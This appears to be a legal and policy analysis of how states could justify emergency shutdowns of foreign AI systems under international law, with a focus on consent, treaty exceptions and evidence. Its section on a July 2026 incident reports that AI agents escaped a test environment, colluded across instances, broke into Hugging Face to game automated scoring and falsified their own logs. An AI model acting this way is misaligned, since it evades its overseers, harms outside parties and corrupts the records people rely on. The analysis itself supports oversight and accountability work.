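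That conclusion supports the deterrence proposal less than it might seem to. Deterrence works only if the rival knows about the threat and changes its plans because of it, so it looks much more like coercion than a secret operation does. Threatening to bomb a data centre could itself breach the Charter, because Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as the use of force. States that take a broad view of sovereignty would object even to quiet sabotage.

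A plea of necessity would not justify disabling an unfinished model, because such a model is at most a possible future danger. The plea would be more plausible if a rival had already lost control of a model that was attacking other countries, but disabling it would then be an emergency response rather than a deterrent.

### How to get permission

The simplest lawful route is to get the other state's consent. In 2005, for example, Indonesia invited the European Union and seven other states to send a monitoring mission. A United Nations commentary explains that consent must be valid, which depends partly on whether the person who gave it had the authority to do so and whether anyone coerced the state. A ministry technician's agreement over the phone is therefore not enough.

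Officials need consent from every country where they plan to act. The data centre owner's permission is not enough, because sovereignty belongs to the state. A government might prefer to shut the system down itself, which would remove the need for consent, so it will often be quicker to ask it to do that.

States could also consent in advance through a treaty. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Schaller uses the 1969 oil-spill convention as a model for cyber emergencies. It requires a state that intervenes to consult, notify those affected and keep its measures proportionate, and it provides for compensation and dispute settlement. But the convention applies on the high seas, and governments would be much more reluctant to let foreign officials disable computers on their own territory.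 Schaller suggests starting with a non-binding code of conduct.

Some proposals for AI treaties go much further. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes schemes in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can withhold them to halt development. A party that used its key under the agreed rules would need no legal defence, because the others had accepted this in advance. However, such a treaty would bind states only while they were members. Finke recommends that a state be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

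The Security Council can act without the consent of the state concerned. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order non-military measures, including cutting communications, or authorise force. Kajtár notes that the Council has repeatedly used these powers against non-state groups since 1990, so the danger would not have to come from a government. But a decision needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Because the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, the Council would struggle to act against one of them unless that developer's government agreed.

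A Council decision may also require states to restrict trade, for example by no longer selling chips and cloud services to the company that runs a dangerous agent. Article XXI(c) of the GATT and its counterpart in the GATS would protect those restrictions. Unlike paragraph (b), paragraph (c) does not contain the words "which it considers", so a panel could check for itself whether the Charter obliged the member to act. A resolution that encouraged states to act would give them a much weaker defence than one that ordered them to.

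## What evidence would the state have to produce?

Under almost any treaty, a state defending an AI shutdown would have to show that it had a genuine security reason. To rely on the necessity defence, it would also have to prove that a grave danger existed when it acted. How hard this is depends on the burden of proof (which side must prove a fact) and the standard of proof (how convincing the evidence must be). Tribunals have said a lot about the burden and much less about the standard.

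### Who has to prove what

The complaining side usually has to prove the breach first, and the state then has to prove its exception or defence. In a 1997 dispute over American limits on Indian wool shirts, the WTO Appellate Body held that whichever side asserts a fact must prove it. Once that side has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption (a prima facie case), it wins the point unless the other side rebuts it.

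| Route | What the state must prove | What the other side must prove | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging clause with a list (GATT, GATS) | A listed circumstance, a security interest and a link between that interest and the measure | The breach | The link must be plausible; none stated for the emergency |
| Self-judging clause without a list (CPTPP, USMCA) | That it invoked the clause for a security reason | The breach, and any bad faith | A plausible link, in investment cases on similar clauses |
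| Clause that says only "necessary" | That the measure really was necessary | The breach | No general standard stated |
| General exceptions | A permitted aim, necessity and no unjustifiable discrimination | The breach, and a possible alternative | A prima facie case, which the other side may rebut |
| Customary necessity | The conditions in Article 25, though one tribunal made investors prove that the state had contributed to the crisis | The breach | The peril must be "objectively established", according to the International Law Commission |

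The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. A government should therefore avoid accusing a foreign state of directing an AI attack unless its legal argument requires the accusation, as claims of self-defence or countermeasures usually do. Investment tribunals mostly ask whether a fact is more likely than not, though they tend to want stronger evidence before finding that a government acted in bad faith.

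In the WTO steel and aluminium disputes, the United States argued that it met its burden simply by telling the panels it had decided that its security required the tariffs. The panels disagreed. In the Hong Kong dispute, the panel reviewed American laws and orders, officials' reports, other governments' statements and press coverage. Much of this showed that the United States was concerned about Hong Kong, but not that relations between governments had broken down. A ministry could make the same mistake with AI by submitting extensive evidence of a model's abilities and almost none of the crisis between states.

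Russia won despite proving very little, because its emergency was so close to war. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen 2021) treats it as an open question whether a state whose emergency is further from armed conflict would face a heavier burden of proof. A state defending an AI shutdown probably would in practice, because the panel could not use common knowledge to fill gaps in the state's evidence, as the panel in Russia's case could with the fighting in Ukraine.

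### Can the state keep its evidence secret?

Russia invoked its right under Article XXI(a) of the GATT to withhold sensitive information, and argued that nobody could require it to explain its measures further. Ukraine replied that Russia could not use that provision to evade its burden of proof.

The WTO panel never settled whether Russia had to disclose secret information, because it could identify the emergency from public facts (WTO, 2019). A government that has discovered a dangerous capability in a foreign AI model may have no public facts to rely on, because only its testers know about the capability.

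The paragraph's scope is also unclear. It begins "Nothing in this Agreement", but a panel's power to request information comes from a separate WTO agreement on settling disputes. A complaining government could therefore argue that the right to withhold information doesn't apply to a panel's requests. The better answer is that the right would be of little use if it ended as soon as a dispute began.

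The International Court of Justice faced a similar refusal in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with heavy loss of life. Albania said the warships' passage had not been innocent, and the Court asked Britain for the naval orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court remarked that it could not know the orders' contents, but it did not hold the refusal against Britain. It judged the passage by what the ships had done.

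The Court was similarly restrained in the genocide case, where Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records. It did not order Serbia to produce full copies and did not openly draw any conclusion from the missing passages. WTO panels have more explicit authority to draw such conclusions. In a 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a government refuses to supply information, although it let stand the panel's decision not to draw one in that case.

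In an AI case, the fairest approach would be to give no weight to evidence that nobody else has seen, without punishing the state for keeping it secret. A government that says only that its tests were alarming but that it can't discuss them has proved nothing about the model.

A state that stays silent about the whole case also takes a risk, though it does not automatically lose. When Saudi Arabia refused to engage with Qatar's evidence, the panel still checked for itself whether Qatar had made a prima facie case on each claim, but it did so with no one contradicting that evidence.

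A state could disclose some of its evidence without making all of it public. The panel in the Russian case adopted special procedures for confidential business information, and a panel could do something similar for AI test results. A ministry could file a public summary, then let the testers answer questions in a closed session. It could also ask an expert whom both governments trust to repeat the test and report only whether the result was the same.

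*Corfu Channel* also helps a state when its opponent controls the evidence. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the minefield, because the mines lay in waters that Albania controlled. The Court therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left "no room for reasonable doubt". Because Albania kept a close watch on the channel, the Court inferred that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. If a developer's home government refused access to servers and logs, a state that had blocked the developer's service could ask for similar treatment, but not for evidence it held itself.

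Britain later swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on what Britain had found. By the same reasoning, a state that broke into a foreign data centre to copy an AI agent's logs might be able to use them in court, but it would still be responsible for the break-in.

### Does precaution lower the threshold?

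The International Law Commission expected experts to disagree about whether a peril exists, how grave it is and whether the proposed response is the only one available. A plea of necessity is judged on the evidence reasonably available at the time, so a later finding that the model was harmless should not by itself defeat it. A government that acted on a hunch probably could not rely on later proof that the model was dangerous.

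Druzin and colleagues think that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They regard precaution as a general principle that also covers AI, because treaties and court decisions have since applied it to public health and product safety. Under a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, for example, a state must act with due diligence as soon as there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

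The boldest version of the argument would reverse the burden of proof. A developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it, because the developer knows the most about it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical but concede that it still lacks enough international support. They also describe a weaker version, in which a state may restrict a risky technology as a precaution but is not obliged to.

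In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty, but held that this approach did not operate as "a reversal of the burden of proof", so Argentina still had to prove its claims about pollution.

The Court gave precaution a larger role in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It treated the "precautionary approach or principle" as a guide to interpreting states' obligations and as part of the due diligence they owe in preventing significant environmental harm. A state may not put off preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. This strengthens the case for a duty to regulate dangerous technology, at least by analogy. But the opinion concerned states' duties to prevent environmental harm, and it did not lower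 the proof they need to excuse a breach of another obligation.

Applying the precautionary principle to AI faces several objections. The principle's legal status is uncertain outside environmental law, and WTO tribunals declined to settle it in disputes over hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops. Critics, including the legal scholar John McGinnis, also argue that AI has definite benefits, while the existential threat is speculative and any regulation can wait until governments know more. Druzin and colleagues, who report McGinnis's argument, answer that waiting for proof makes little sense if the harm would be irreversible. They add that even Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

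That is a good answer to whether a state should regulate, but a weaker one to whether it should break a treaty. An emergency shutdown has risks too, particularly if hospitals rely on the system, so precaution can count against a shutdown as well as for it. States can also use precaution to disguise protectionism. The EU's courts address this by requiring precautionary measures to be objective and non-discriminatory, which would be a sensible condition for AI too.

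Precaution therefore helps a state most under the general exceptions, where the asbestos ruling already leaves room for it. Under a self-judging clause, precaution can help show that officials were sincere. Under customary necessity, it might persuade a tribunal to require less proof of the details of a danger, but the state must still prove that the danger existed.

The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health offers a better legal model for acting on incomplete evidence. It lets a member adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the member must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The agreement does not cover AI services, but a government could design its shutdown order the same way. It would then have a much better answer to the charge that it had acted on mere suspicion.

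### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several of its models on difficult hacking tasks. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it.

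Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Such records would give a tribunal unusually direct evidence of what an AI system did and why. OpenAI and Hugging Face also published their accounts.

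The investigation had limits that an opposing lawyer would raise. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

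A reader commenting under the online post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the American transport safety board has after a crash. The criticism is fair, and METR also wants more access for future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. A state could give its own investigators these powers by law, which would make their findings far more useful in a dispute.

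Another problem, peculiar to AI, is that the suspected system may have altered its own logs. The agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A state should therefore check any logs that the system could have altered against records from the victim and the network provider. Hugging Face's account is valuable because it includes evidence from the company's own systems.

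The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its investigation show how hard it would have been for a state to plead necessity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and the independent report came out on 26 August.

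During the attack, a government could have proved that there was a danger but not where it came from. By the time it could name the source, the attack was over, and the government would have needed evidence that the danger continued. A later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure might have provided some of that evidence, but the independent investigation did not cover the compromise.

The evidence would also have supported some orders much better than others. Forlini writes that an unreleased research model led the effort, together with a model that OpenAI has since released, and that the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products. This is good evidence for stopping such tests until OpenAI could contain them, but much weaker evidence for blocking its public chatbot, because a tribunal would want to know whether the public version could do the same. The attack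 also hit a platform for AI developers, not a hospital or a power grid, so it is doubtful that it threatened an essential interest gravely enough for Article 25.

### How much is each kind of evidence worth?

The International Court of Justice explained its general approach to evidence in a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and that approach suits AI evidence well. The court prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It is cautious about material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source, and it pays particular attention to statements against the speaker's own interest.

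**Incident logs** are the best proof that a danger is already present, if the state can show nobody tampered with them. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened next, so to prove a grave and imminent peril, the state would also need someone to explain what the agent could still reach and how quickly.

Independent investigations are more persuasive than the state's own account, but they usually finish too late to justify the original order. They are most useful for deciding whether to extend or lift a shutdown.

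**Capability tests** can produce evidence before anyone gets hurt, so they are the most likely basis for an emergency order. A good test report names the exact version of the model, describes its safeguards and gives the number of attempts and successes. It should also compare the model with its rivals and with what an attacker could do without AI. In June 2026 the comparison was missing, and Anthropic's later tests of other models showed that it was the most important part. A second team should repeat the test if there is time.

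**Developers' own reports** need careful reading. A tribunal would give considerable weight to OpenAI's concession that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, because the admission was against the company's interest. A developer that calls its new model the best in the world at finding software flaws may be advertising. Omissions matter too, and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

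**Expert forecasts** are the weakest evidence of a particular danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a survey helps show that a government's concern is sincere and widely shared, but it cannot show that a particular model is dangerous now. If a state relies on experts, it should call them as witnesses so the other side can question them. In the pulp mill case, the Court criticised both countries for presenting their scientists as advocates rather than witnesses.

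None of these is enough alone in a difficult case. A strong file would combine a test of what the model can do, a log or intelligence report showing that someone is using that capability, and an independent check on both. Under a self-judging clause, one credible test might establish a plausible link to security, though the GATS would still require an emergency.

### What the June directive lacked

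Much less evidence is public about the basis for the order against Anthropic than about the July intrusion. Officials published neither the order nor any test results, so the best public technical evidence came from Anthropic.

Just Security explains that the Commerce Department had often used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers. Secrecy is easier to justify in those cases than for an order that covers every foreigner, because publishing the letter might reveal how officials had learned about the buyer.

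Just Security also suggests that the department could have ended the speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Officials could have done this without revealing the jailbreak itself. A few paragraphs on these points would have answered most of what a tribunal would ask under any of the exceptions.

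The United States may hold better evidence that it has not released. It could still use some of any such evidence in a dispute, but a document written for the litigation would carry less weight than one written on 12 June. The comparison with July is a little unfair, because officials in June had to act before any disaster, while the July investigators had weeks to study one. The need to act early explains why the June evidence was incomplete, but not why officials published none of it.

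Almost all the public evidence about the July intrusion came from companies and researchers who chose to share it. A state that needs such evidence quickly can't depend on voluntary disclosure. It should be able to order a developer to preserve its logs, model weights and test results, and it should do so in the shutdown order.

### What to write down on the day

Even in an emergency, officials can usually find time to write two or three pages. Suppose a ministry is about to block a foreign AI service that helps users break into power-station control systems. Its record should cover five things:

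- **The danger:** what the service did, which version the ministry tested, who ran the test and how often it succeeded. The record should name the interest at risk and explain why the harm could happen before a slower response would work. If the ministry may rely on the emergency clause, it should also describe the crisis between governments.
- **The alternatives tried:** when officials contacted the developer and its home government, what they asked for and what answer they got. If they contacted nobody, they should say why. They should also explain why throttling, a filter or disconnecting the power stations would not have been enough.
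- **The scope:** which models, functions, users and places the order covers, and why a narrower one would have failed. The ministry should list any hospitals or other essential services that depend on the system, at home or abroad, and say what it did to protect them.
- **The review date:** a day within the next week or two on which the order ends unless officials renew it in writing. The record should state what would let the service return, such as a filter that passes a specified test.
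- **Similar domestic systems:** which ones the ministry tested, and the results. If it left one online, it should give a reason connected to the danger. If it had no time to test them, it should set a date for doing so.

The ministry should publish as much of this as it safely can and keep the rest in a sealed, dated annex that names the responsible officials. It should also record its own experts' doubts and explain why it acted despite them. Written doubts can hurt a state's case, as they hurt Hungary's, but omitting them would be worse, because they tend to come to light anyway and the omission would then look like bad faith.
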